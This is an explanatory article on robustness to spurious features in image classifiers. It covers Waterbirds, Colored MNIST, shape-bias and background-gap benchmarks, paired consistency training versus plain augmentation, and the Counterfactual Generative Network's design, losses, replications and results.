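# Training image classifiers on counterfactual pairs and recombined images

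## Spurious features, edited pairs and two ways to train on them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels on a set of example pictures. Nothing in training indicates which part of a picture the label refers to. If most photographs of gulls and ducks also show water, a network can score well by detecting water, but it will misclassify a gull in a wood.

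Since about 2017, researchers have worked on two remedies. The first gives the network an image and an edited copy that should get the same label, and uses a training loss that penalizes differences between the two predictions. The second uses a generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background to produce images in which these properties no longer occur in their usual combinations, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and trains a classifier on them. Altered images can also be added to the training set as ordinary examples, without a special loss, which raises the question of whether penalizing different predictions on pairs works any better.

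### Waterbirds and water

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds that made the waterbird failure measurable. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and sorted them into two classes: waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (all other species). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have an ocean or lake behind them and 5% have a forest. The proportions are reversed for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on these images labeled all of them correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

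The water is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the image that goes with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. The bird's bill, feet and outline are core features, which make the label correct and stay tied to it when conditions change. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) makes a similar distinction between "core" and "style" features, with style including brightness, posture and image quality. In one of its tests, the training photographs of people with glasses had lower image quality than those of people without. The network's error rate was about 2% on new photographs with the same difference in quality, and 65% when the photographs of people without glasses had the lower quality instead.

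Whether a property counts as spurious is partly a human decision. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant, or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. The answer depends on what the classifier is for, and cannot be determined from photographs of grey elephants.

### Interventions, counterfactuals and edited pairs

Changing the background "and nothing else" has an exact meaning in the theory of causation. A structural causal model is a list of assignments, one for each variable, and each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and some random noise. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, write it as

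Sⱼ := fⱼ(PAⱼ, Uⱼ)

where Sⱼ is the variable, PAⱼ stands for its direct causes (its "parents"), Uⱼ is the noise, and fⱼ is the rule, or mechanism, that computes the variable from them. The noise terms are independent of one another. A toy model of bird photographs could have four lines. The first picks the kind of bird. The second produces the bird's appearance from its kind, with noise for species, plumage and posture. The third produces the background, which also depends on the kind, since waterbirds mostly live near water, with noise for where the photographer happened to stand. The last line combines appearance and background into a picture.

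An intervention replaces one assignment and leaves the others unchanged. Setting the background to "forest" for every bird makes the model generate a new population of pictures in which both gulls and sparrows have trees behind them. This removes the link between label and background, but no new picture corresponds to any particular old one. A counterfactual starts from a single picture, keeps the noise values that produced it, and reruns the model with the changed assignment, so the same gull, in the same posture, now stands in front of trees.

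Real photographs do not come with their noise values, so pasting a forest behind a gull gives only an approximation, with sea light still on the feathers and perhaps a seam around the outline. A counterfactual edit is a copy of this kind, with one chosen factor changed and everything else kept the same as far as the editing tool allows. An image and its counterfactual edit form an edited pair when both should get the same prediction, so the edit has to leave the label and the core features intact. Replacing the sea behind a gull with a forest meets this condition, but replacing the gull with a robin does not, because it changes the bird that the label describes.

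*From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two predictions should be equal, not merely both correct. The classifier one would like to find is the optimally robust one, whose worst-case loss is smallest across a set of environments that differ only in spurious features. The paper proves that this classifier gives equal outputs on any two counterfactual images that come from the same noise in two such environments. The proof assumes that whatever changes between environments does not cause the label, directly or indirectly. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use a different causal model, in which the label causes both kinds of feature but outside influences can alter only the style features. Under both models, predictions should not change when only the background does.

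Pairs can also be made without an image editor. Bai and colleagues mention the same dog on grass and on a paved road, or the same patient X-rayed on two machines, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use several photographs of one person. In each case, the pair provides information that the labels alone do not, namely that the difference between the two images is irrelevant. Bai and colleagues think a classifier probably can't be robust without some such information, because a cause and an effect of the label can both predict it well in the training data.

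### Two objectives

Take n training images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and suppose that each image xᵢ has an edit xᵢ′ with the same label. Write f(x) for the classifier's output, typically a probability for each class, and ℓ for the classification loss, which is small when the output gives the correct label a high probability. Plain augmentation puts originals and edits in one heap and minimises

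A(f) = Σᵢ { ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) }

Paired training adds a pair penalty:

P(f) = A(f) + λ Σᵢ d(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ′))

Here d is a distance between two outputs, such as their squared difference, and λ weights the penalty relative to the classification loss. At λ = 0 the two objectives are the same. Shuffling the edits among images of the same class doesn't change A(f), so only the penalty uses the information about which edit came from which original.

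Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared two objectives of this kind in 2017. Their penalty is the variance of the predictions across a group of images of one object, which for a group of two is a quarter of the squared difference between the predictions. For augmented data, the group is a source image and its copies. In the data augmentation literature, the two approaches are also called DA-ERM (ordinary loss minimisation on the augmented set) and DAC (consistency regularisation), as in *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (2023).

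The objectives can rank two classifiers differently. For example, one classifier might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 for a gull over the sea and 0.60 for the same gull in front of a forest, while a second gives 0.75 for both images. Under plain augmentation with the usual logarithmic loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label), the first classifier is better, with a total loss of 0.52 against 0.58. Adding the squared difference of the two probabilities, with λ = 1, raises the first classifier's total to 0.67 and leaves the second's at 0.58, which makes the second better.

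Both of these classifiers could still improve. A classifier that labels every original and every edit correctly, however, already gives both images in each pair the same label. If it does so with full confidence, its classification loss and its penalty are both zero, so it minimises both objectives whatever the value of λ. Large networks often come close to this state. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy even on the 56 waterbirds on land. This raises the question of what the penalty can add.

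The classifier scored perfectly on the training birds but only 60.0% on new images, and agreement on the training pairs may likewise fail to carry over to other pairs. Many different classifiers fit the same training images, and a penalty might influence which one training produces. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) argues something similar for limited data. The objectives can also lead to different results when some labels are wrong, because a perfect fit is then no longer desirable.

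### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST adds a spurious colour to MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. At least two versions are in use, and a classifier's score on one is weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues made a two-colour version for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The label records only whether the digit is below five. They flip it at random in a quarter of the images, so a classifier that recognises every digit scores 75%. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in another, but in only 10% at test time. Standard training reached 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, while a network that received only grey images got 73.0% on the test. Large-scale pretraining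 does not prevent this failure. Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and its accuracy fell from 85.2% on data like the training set to 9.3% on the test.

Sauer and Geiger use a ten-colour version of MNIST. In the training images each digit has its own colour, with slight random variation, and in the test images colours are assigned at random. Their standard classifier scored 99.5% in training and 35.9% at test, where chance is 10%. They also built two harder variants. Double-colored MNIST encodes the label in the background colour as well, and Wildlife MNIST replaces the plain colours with striped and veined textures. Standard classifiers scored about chance at test on both.

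### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where it does worst. Waterbirds has four of these combinations, called groups. A classifier that detects only water is right about every bird in its usual surroundings and wrong about every other bird. On data with the same group proportions as the training set, its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

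Sagawa and colleagues report averages weighted by those training shares, although their test set splits each class evenly between land and water. Waterbirds on land therefore count for about 1.2% of the average, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

The 60.0% from standard training is a low baseline. A table in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for group DRO and 86.7% for JTT. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group and needs to know the group of every training image, while JTT uses group labels only for validation. Gains from edited pairs should be compared with those figures too. The score is also somewhat sensitive to the make-up of the minority group. In experiments in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*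 (2025), changing that make-up cut one strong method's worst-group accuracy by about 34.7%. The same paper includes a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so the original evidently contains some labelling errors.

### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, across 16 classes such as cat, elephant, clock and truck. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A classifier's shape bias is the number of images it assigns to the shape's class, divided by the number it assigns to either the shape's or the texture's class. If it assigns 300 images to the shape's class, 700 to the texture's class and 280 to other classes, its shape bias is 300/1,000, or 30%.

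People scored 95.9%. A ResNet-50 scored 22.1% when trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 81% when trained instead on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings.

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how accurately a network recognizes either shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because texture recognition has got worse. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose among all their classes, not just the 16, average accuracy on the cue-conflict images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture, so most answers matched neither.

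Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the usual reading. They removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy, and when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept 28%. They conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape (edges and parts of objects). A rise in shape bias is therefore decent evidence that training has changed how a network resolves these conflicts, but much weaker evidence that it now relies on core features in ordinary photographs.

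### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. They then gave each object a background from another image of its own class (Mixed-Same) or from an image of a random class (Mixed-Rand). The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. It was 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand.

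Mixed-Same is the right baseline because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. The same network scored 96.2% on the untouched images, 13.9 points higher than on Mixed-Same, where the new background still comes from the same class. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a classifier is good, since one that guesses at random has no gap, so the gap should be reported with the accuracies. The gap also varies between studies. Sauer and Geiger measured 7.3 points for their own ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

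Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, extended this two-way comparison by pasting objects onto backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes. They tested 35 networks, including vision transformers and CLIP. Every network lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 points between the most and the least related backgrounds. When they painted the object out, six representative networks still predicted its exact class 13.3% of the time on average.

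## A generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background

The Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN), which Sauer and Geiger published in 2021, has one part that draws an object's silhouette, another that draws its surface texture, and a third that draws the background. A fixed formula combines their outputs into one image. Each part takes its own class label, so the network can produce a triumphal arch with elephant skin in front of a viaduct. An image whose shape, texture and background classes are chosen independently is called a recombined image. Sauer and Geiger train classifiers on these images, which only makes sense if each part controls its own factor and nothing else.

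### Independent mechanisms

The design assumes that images come from the kind of process described in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017), in which a system's variables are generated by autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other. These modules are the mechanisms of a structural causal model, such as the four lines of the toy model of bird photographs. Because they don't influence each other, an intervention can replace one and leave the rest alone. They don't inform each other in the sense that knowing exactly how one works doesn't help anyone work out another. For example, knowing how seas and forests end up behind birds doesn't help explain how plumage varies. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes a formal version of this condition. If each mechanism is written as a string of bits, compressing the strings together should save no space over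 compressing them one by one.

Independent mechanisms can still produce dependent variables. In the bird model, the kind of bird affects both appearance and background, so gulls and water occur together even though a separate rule produces each. Much earlier work on separating the factors of an image assumed that the factors themselves were statistically independent. That assumption is false for any dataset with a spurious feature, but the mechanisms behind such a dataset can still be independent.

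Sauer and Geiger still have to assume in advance that an ImageNet picture has three factors and how these combine, and they say this assumption is substantially stronger than what more general methods need. Real photographs fit it only approximately. For example, a sunlit meadow reflects some green light onto a white dog.

### Why ordinary generators miss unseen combinations

An image generator is a network that turns random noise, often together with a class label, into an image. Training pushes its outputs towards the distribution of the training images. If every zero in the training set is red, a generator that matches this distribution perfectly draws only red zeros, and a green zero counts as an error.

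Sauer and Geiger show this with a β-VAE trained on the ten-colour version of MNIST. A β-VAE is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, and it is meant to give each factor a separate number. The network learned neat clusters, but changing either of its two numbers altered both the digit and the colour, and adding more numbers didn't solve the problem. The Autonomous Vision Group, the laboratory behind the CGN, notes on its project page that the network's output contains red zeros and yellow eights but no blue zeros.

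*Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018) found that ordinary generators can produce some new combinations, and that this depends strongly on how many combinations the training set contains. The same seems to hold for diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. Coloured MNIST is close to the worst case by this standard, because its training set contains only ten of the 100 possible combinations of ten digits and ten colours.

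Giving a generator a separate input for each factor isn't enough either. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a given position, with the horizontal and vertical coordinates as separate inputs, and left some positions out of training. Standard networks failed at the missing positions because their later layers mixed the coordinates back together. Networks that had to render each coordinate in pixel space performed well, even with little data. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that an encoder that separated the conditions improved accuracy on unseen combinations only marginally, and that longer training didn't help.

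It is unsettled how far this limit goes. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) conjecture that in some settings no technique applied after training can efficiently make an ordinary diffusion model produce the missing combinations. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) got mixed results when testing whether diffusion models could generate scenes with more objects than their training images contained. One model that failed began to succeed once Bradley forced each region of the image to depend on only a few pixels and conditions. In both Bradley's and Liang's experiments, building the separation into the network worked where training alone had not. The CGN is an earlier example of the same idea, since each of its parts must produce its own full-sized map before the maps are combined.

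### Three parts and a fixed composer

Sauer and Geiger write the generator as a structural causal model with four assignments:

M := f_shape(Y₁, U₁)

F := f_text(Y₂, U₂)

B := f_bg(Y₃, U₃)

X := C(M, F, B)

The Ys are class labels and the Us are noise. M is the mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, with 1 for the object and 0 for the background. F is the texture map, a whole image filled with the object's surface, so that a dalmatian's spotted coat runs to all four edges with no dog visible. B is the background, a whole image of the scene with the object gone. The last assignment is the composer:

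x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Suppose that at one pixel the texture map is elephant grey, with red, green and blue values of (120, 110, 100), and the background is meadow green, with values of (40, 160, 60). If m = 1, the pixel is elephant grey, and if m = 0, it is meadow green. If m = 0.9, the red value is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 40 = 112, the green value is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 160 = 115, and the blue value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96. If m = 0.5, the result is (80, 135, 80), a green that matches neither the elephant nor the meadow.

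The composer has no weights to train. It also limits "shape" in this network to the silhouette. An elephant's eye and the folds of its ear lie inside the silhouette, so they must come from the texture map. Much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape therefore counts as texture here.

During training, all three parts receive the same label and the same noise, and the composite should look like an ordinary picture of one class. After training, each part can have its own label. Changing only the background's label while keeping the same noise gives a counterfactual edit of a generated image. Drawing all three labels at random gives a recombined image.

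The MNIST version is simpler. Digits don't need a coherent scene behind them, so Sauer and Geiger replace the background part with a second texture part and train everything from scratch.

### What BigGAN and U²-Net contribute

For ImageNet, the CGN depends on two networks that other researchers had already trained. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which generates an image of whichever ImageNet class it receives as input. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning it was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real photographs. All three parts of the CGN start with the weights of a BigGAN that generates 256-by-256-pixel images. A separate BigGAN, whose weights stay fixed, supplies the target images during training, so the CGN itself trains on no photographs.

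U²-Net performs salient object detection, which means it finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and outputs a mask of it. *U²-Net* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the network, and the copy in the CGN was trained on 10,553 images. It does not distinguish between classes of object. In the shape part, it produces a mask from the picture that BigGAN generates. At first this mask can include the wrong things, such as parts of trees in a picture of an elephant. Training then adjusts BigGAN, which starts to generate odd pictures with exaggerated features. These make the relevant object stand out, so U²-Net selects only that object.

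Sauer and Geiger describe their supervision as class labels plus certain built-in biases. Those biases include what BigGAN has learned about the appearance of a thousand classes and what U²-Net has learned about object boundaries, which ImageNet's labels don't record. Anyone building a CGN for another kind of image would need substitutes for both models.

### The losses and the shortcuts they block

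The reconstruction loss prevents the three parts from minimizing their own losses with output that makes no sense when combined. The unchanged BigGAN and the three parts receive the same noise and label, and the loss compares BigGAN's image with the composite. It is the sum of the absolute pixel differences and a perceptual loss, which compares how VGG16, a pre-trained classifier, responds to the two images. A GAN's usual adversarial loss was good enough for MNIST but did not scale to ImageNet.

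On its own, however, it does not make the parts separate. The texture and background parts both start as BigGAN, so at first each draws the whole target picture g. The composer then returns m ⊙ g + (1 − m) ⊙ g = g, whatever the mask m is. Later, the texture part can still draw the whole picture under a mask of ones, or the background part can do so under a mask of zeros.

**Shape.** The shape loss has two terms. For each pixel, the first is the binary entropy

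−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

which is 1 at m = 0.5, about 0.47 at m = 0.9 and 0 at m = 0 or m = 1. Minimising it pushes the mask towards a clean cut-out and blocks translucent mixtures like the murky green pixel. The second term bounds the area. If μ is the average of the mask over all pixels, the intended penalty is

max(0, 0.1 − μ) + max(0, μ − 0.9)

so the object should occupy between 10% and 90% of the picture. (The formula printed in the paper has 0.1 in both places, which would push every mask towards exactly 10%, but the accompanying text gives the interval.) This term blocks masks made entirely of ones or zeros.

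**Texture.** The texture part could still draw a whole elephant on a savannah, with the mask then cutting the elephant out. That texture map would be useless for covering a cat, whose outline falls elsewhere. To prevent this, the training procedure takes 36 patches of 15 by 15 pixels from the places in the composite where the mask is closest to 1, arranges them in a six-by-six grid, and enlarges the grid to full size. The texture loss is the perceptual difference between the texture map and this grid. Since the grid has no outline and, ideally, no background, the object's surface gradually spreads over the whole map. The patches are large enough to preserve small structures such as an eye. For MNIST, a layer that cuts the texture part's output into patches and shuffles them is enough, but on ImageNet this would destroy too much structure.

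**Background.** The background part could also leave the elephant in place, since the composer covers it up. To prevent this, U²-Net, with fixed weights, detects salient objects in the background image, and the loss is the saliency it finds. During training, the object shrinks and disappears, and BigGAN fills the hole with plausible scenery. Sauer and Geiger tried existing methods for filling holes in images, but the classical ones slowed training too much and the neural ones worked badly on synthetic pictures.

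These losses can coexist because the composer leaves out the texture map where the mask is 0 and the background where it is 1. The reconstruction loss keeps the visible regions close to BigGAN's image, while the texture and background losses change the hidden regions. The composite therefore changes only slightly during training, while the maps it is built from change a lot.

### A high score can mean a failed separation

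To find out what each loss does, Sauer and Geiger switched off one at a time. They judged the results by the Inception score, which uses a classifier called Inception to grade generated images. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, give the definition

IS = exp( E KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where p(y|x) is the classifier's probabilities for one image, p(y) is their average over all images, KL measures how far the first is from the second, and E averages over the images. The score is high when the classifier is sure about each image and the images cover many classes. For a thousand classes it can range from 1 to 1,000. Brock and colleagues report 234 for ImageNet's real validation images at this size.

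Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*. The table gives the Inception score and the average mask value μ from both studies.

| Losses in use | Score, Sauer and Geiger | μ | Score, Bagad and colleagues | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 130.2 | 0.3 | 156.1 | 0.3 |
| No shape loss | 85.9 | 0.2 | 100.8 | 0.3 |
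| No texture loss | 198.4 | 0.9 | 186.5 | 0.4 |
| No background loss | 195.6 | 0.1 | 200.9 | 0.1 |
| No reconstruction loss | 38.4 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 0.4 |

Unmodified BigGAN scores 202.9. Removing the shape or reconstruction loss from the CGN lowers its score, as expected. Removing the texture or background loss raises it almost to BigGAN's level, so by this measure the full CGN looks much worse than either of those versions.

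The reduced versions score well because they have nearly turned back into BigGAN. In Sauer and Geiger's run without the texture loss, μ rose to 0.9, so the texture part drew nearly the whole picture, including the scene. Without the background loss, μ fell to 0.1, and the background part drew nearly everything instead. These are the two shortcuts described above, with μ stopped at the limits of its permitted range. Such a network makes attractive pictures as long as all its parts share a label. Given a cat's shape, an elephant's texture and a reef background, it would produce roughly an ordinary elephant picture or an ordinary reef picture, depending on which part had taken over.

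The score can't detect this, because it applies only to composites whose parts share a label. It would be misleading for recombined images, because even a perfect image of a cat shape with elephant skin might well get an uncertain classification and therefore a lower score. Sauer and Geiger therefore judge the recombined images by eye, and indirectly by the classifiers they train on them.

The average mask value, μ, isn't a reliable test of separation either. Without the texture loss, Bagad and colleagues got a μ of 0.4, which looks acceptable, but the texture maps still contained background. They conclude that the texture loss is necessary, but that the two numbers may not be enough to show it. They also ran most experiments only once, so their evidence is limited.

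The exact scores deserve little weight, because an Inception score depends on how many images are used to compute it, and Sauer and Geiger don't report their number. Bagad and colleagues chose 2,000 because this gave scores similar to the published ones. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, increased the number of images until the score of the released CGN levelled off at about 198. Separating the parts may therefore reduce image quality less than the drop from 202.9 to 130.2 suggests. The order of the rows is more reliable, since both studies found that dropping the texture or background loss improves the score.

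### A billion combinations and the cost of training

With 1,000 classes and three parts, there are one billion (1,000³) combinations of labels. All three labels agree in only 1,000 of them. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. Each combination also gives many different pictures, because the noise varies the silhouette, surface and scene within a class. The paper's examples include a pirate ship with the texture of a banana and a hyena dog with the texture of a school bus.

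Sauer and Geiger trained the CGN in 12 hours on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. They processed one image at a time to fit the card's memory and added up the gradients of 4,000 steps before each weight update. They contrast this with BigGAN's training, which they say took up to 48 hours on 512 cores of Google's specialised processors. Brock and colleagues report using 512 cores for a larger image size and 256 cores for the 256-pixel model. The CGN's 12 hours are in addition to BigGAN's training time.

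The replications took longer. With the published code's default settings, training would have taken Bagad and colleagues more than 200 hours, but they cut this to about 20 with a second settings file. Ankit and colleagues estimated 167 hours and gave up on training the ImageNet version. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal image generators, describes the CGN as computationally demanding. Twenty hours on one card is still modest, so that description seems fair mainly where no suitable BigGAN exists. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that the fixed architecture doesn't carry over to data with an unknown number of factors. This objection is harder to answer. Later generators, some of them simpler, divide images up in other ways.

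### Known faults

When the object is small, the texture map can include background. For a bird high in the sky, the map shows large areas of sky because a 15-pixel patch centred on the bird includes some of its surroundings. The area bound probably makes this worse by pushing the mask to cover at least 10% of the picture even when the bird covers less. Sauer and Geiger suggest adapting the patch size to the object. Bagad and colleagues saw the same mixing of texture and background in pictures of skiers on snow, and Ankit and colleagues found it in the classes "cliff dwelling" and "American chameleon", where the composite could have no visible subject.

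Large objects leave traces in the background image, such as a dog's snout. Sauer and Geiger don't regard this as a problem for recombined images, because a new object will cover the traces. However, a small or off-centre object may not cover them.

The composites are also less realistic than BigGAN's own pictures. Sauer and Geiger attribute this to the constraints and to the simple composer, which pastes a surface into an outline without adjusting either to the scene. They propose adding a small network after the composer to refine the result. Bagad and colleagues found shape, texture and background easy to recognise in the recombined ImageNet images but called the images highly unrealistic. Separating the parts occasionally improves a picture. BigGAN sometimes draws elephants with too many legs, and some composites lack the extra legs, perhaps because the shape part learns a typical outline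 for each class.

On MNIST, the published code didn't always train properly. Bagad and colleagues found that the masks of some digits collapsed into a black disc with a white border and never recovered. They largely fixed this by adding a loss that penalises mask values within three pixels of the image's edge, which handwritten digits rarely reach.

The design assumes one main object in front of one background, so it can't handle complex scenes. Bagad and colleagues show this with the class "confectionery", and Sauer and Geiger expect the same difficulty with medical images, which have no clear boundary between object and background.

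## Classifiers trained on recombined images

### Independent labels and an ordinary loss

To train a classifier, Sauer and Geiger generate recombined images with the CGN, drawing the classes for shape, texture and background uniformly and independently. They label each image with only one of its three classes. For example, an ostrich silhouette filled with strawberry skin in front of a coral reef gets the label "ostrich" if the classifier is supposed to learn shape. The training set also includes real images with their usual labels.

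The classifier minimises the ordinary classification loss, without a pair penalty, so this is plain augmentation. Its invariance comes from the independent draws. Since the texture map F and the background B contain no information about the shape's class Y₁, only the mask M matters:

p(Y₁ | M, F, B) = p(Y₁ | M)

The usual logarithmic loss is smallest when the classifier outputs the probability on the left, which depends only on the silhouette. Strawberry skin appears equally often with every shape, so a classifier that reacted to it would make worse predictions. Robotics researchers use a similar technique called domain randomisation, in which they vary everything irrelevant to a task, but they do this in an existing simulator, while the CGN has to learn one.

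Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* that drawing the core feature independently of the rest is enough to break its link with the spurious features, even if the spurious features still depend on each other. Randomising only the spurious features also breaks this link. The CGN needs three independent draws because Sauer and Geiger also want classifiers for texture and background.

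The equation holds only for the recombined images. Including real images partly restores the correlation between shape and texture, because the two always belong to the same class in a real image. With ten classes and equal numbers of real and recombined images, the texture's class matches the label in 55% of the training set (all the real images and a tenth of the recombined ones). Shape still determines every label, but texture helps predict the label when the outline is ambiguous.

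### Several images from one noise vector

The noise determines which member of a class appears, such as which handwritten seven. Sauer and Geiger compared two methods of generating images, one that draws fresh noise for every image and one that keeps the noise and the digit and changes only the colours. The second method gives up to ten versions of the same seven on ten-colour MNIST, and it produced better classifiers. They suggest that several versions give a steadier signal of which factor matters.

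The ten sevens are in effect a set of edited pairs, but the loss does not use the link between them. Only the training set changes, so that 100,000 images contain 10,000 different digits in ten colours each instead of 100,000 digits in one colour each. Bagad and colleagues repeated the comparison and found no significant difference, so the evidence that this grouping helps under an ordinary loss is weak.

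The total number of recombined images has a clearer effect. With 50,000 real digits, Sauer and Geiger found that adding fewer than 10,000 recombined ones barely helped, and that adding more always improved test accuracy. The small benefit at first makes sense, since with 10,000 the colour still matches the label in 85% of the training set. Bagad and colleagues saw a large gain between 10,000 and 100,000 images, but little beyond that.

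### One backbone and three heads

For MNIST, Sauer and Geiger train a single classifier to predict the shape's class. For ImageNet, they train three classifiers that share a backbone, a pretrained ResNet-50 without its last layer, which turns an image into a list of features. Each classifier has its own last layer, called a head, which turns those features into scores for the 1,000 classes.

On a recombined image, the loss compares each head's output with the class of that head's factor. For an image with the shape of an ostrich and the texture of a strawberry, the shape head is trained to answer "ostrich" and the texture head "strawberry". On a real photograph, the loss applies to the average of the three heads' scores. Each batch contains 256 real and 256 recombined images. A smaller share of recombined images gave worse results, and a larger share lengthened training without improving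 the results.

The ensemble's final answer comes from averaging the heads' log-probabilities. For each class c, it computes

⅓ { log p_shape(c) + log p_text(c) + log p_bg(c) }

and picks the class with the highest value. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the three probabilities, so a head that considers a class almost impossible can nearly veto it. Suppose that for the ostrich with strawberry skin, the shape head gives "ostrich" 0.90 and "strawberry" 0.05, the texture head gives them 0.01 and 0.90, and the background head gives both 0.05. The geometric means are 0.077 for "ostrich" and 0.131 for "strawberry", so the ensemble answers "strawberry" although its shape head is right.

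The ensemble is therefore not invariant to texture or background. On most of the recombined images that Bagad and colleagues inspected, wrong labels from the other two heads overrode the shape head's correct label. Anyone who needs a classifier that ignores texture has to use the shape head alone.

### Results on MNIST

The table gives accuracy on the test digits, whose colours or textures are random (chance is 10%).

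| Training images | Ten-colour MNIST | Double-colored MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Real and ordinary generated | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Real and recombined | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Real and recombined, Bagad and colleagues | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Real and recombined, Ankit and colleagues, released generator | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Real and recombined, Ankit and colleagues, retrained generator | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |

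The first three rows are Sauer and Geiger's results. The ordinary generated images come from a GAN without separate parts, so they keep the link between digit and colour. They hardly help, so the gain from recombined images must come from the new combinations rather than from the extra data or its synthetic origin. The experiment did not test a pair penalty on the same images, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

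Two earlier methods were less accurate. LNTL ("Learning Not to Learn") trains a network to discard information about a known spurious feature. It reached 81.8% accuracy on ten-colour MNIST but only 11.5% on Wildlife MNIST. Invariant risk minimisation trains a network to use features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. It reached 76.8% on Wildlife MNIST with five environments and 11.3% with two.

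LNTL requires knowing in advance that colour is spurious, and the CGN's classifier requires knowing that shape is core. Sauer and Geiger show that this can be learned by comparing classifiers across environments. On Double-colored MNIST, they used recombined images to train one classifier for the digit's shape, one for its colour and one for the background colour. They tested all three in environments where the colours agreed with the label 90%, 95% and 100% of the time. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the background classifier's rose from 82.5% to 90.2%. The stable accuracy of the shape classifier identifies shape as the core feature, whereas choosing the most accurate classifier would have selected background colour in two of the three environments.

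Both replications support the main result when they use the released generator, although their results on Wildlife MNIST are erratic. It is unclear whether including real images in training helps. The paper describes a training set of real and recombined images, but the published code uses only recombined ones. Dropping the real images raised the Wildlife MNIST score from 62.8% to 81.4% in the replication by Bagad and colleagues, but lowered it from 88.4% to 85.1% in the one by Ankit and colleagues.

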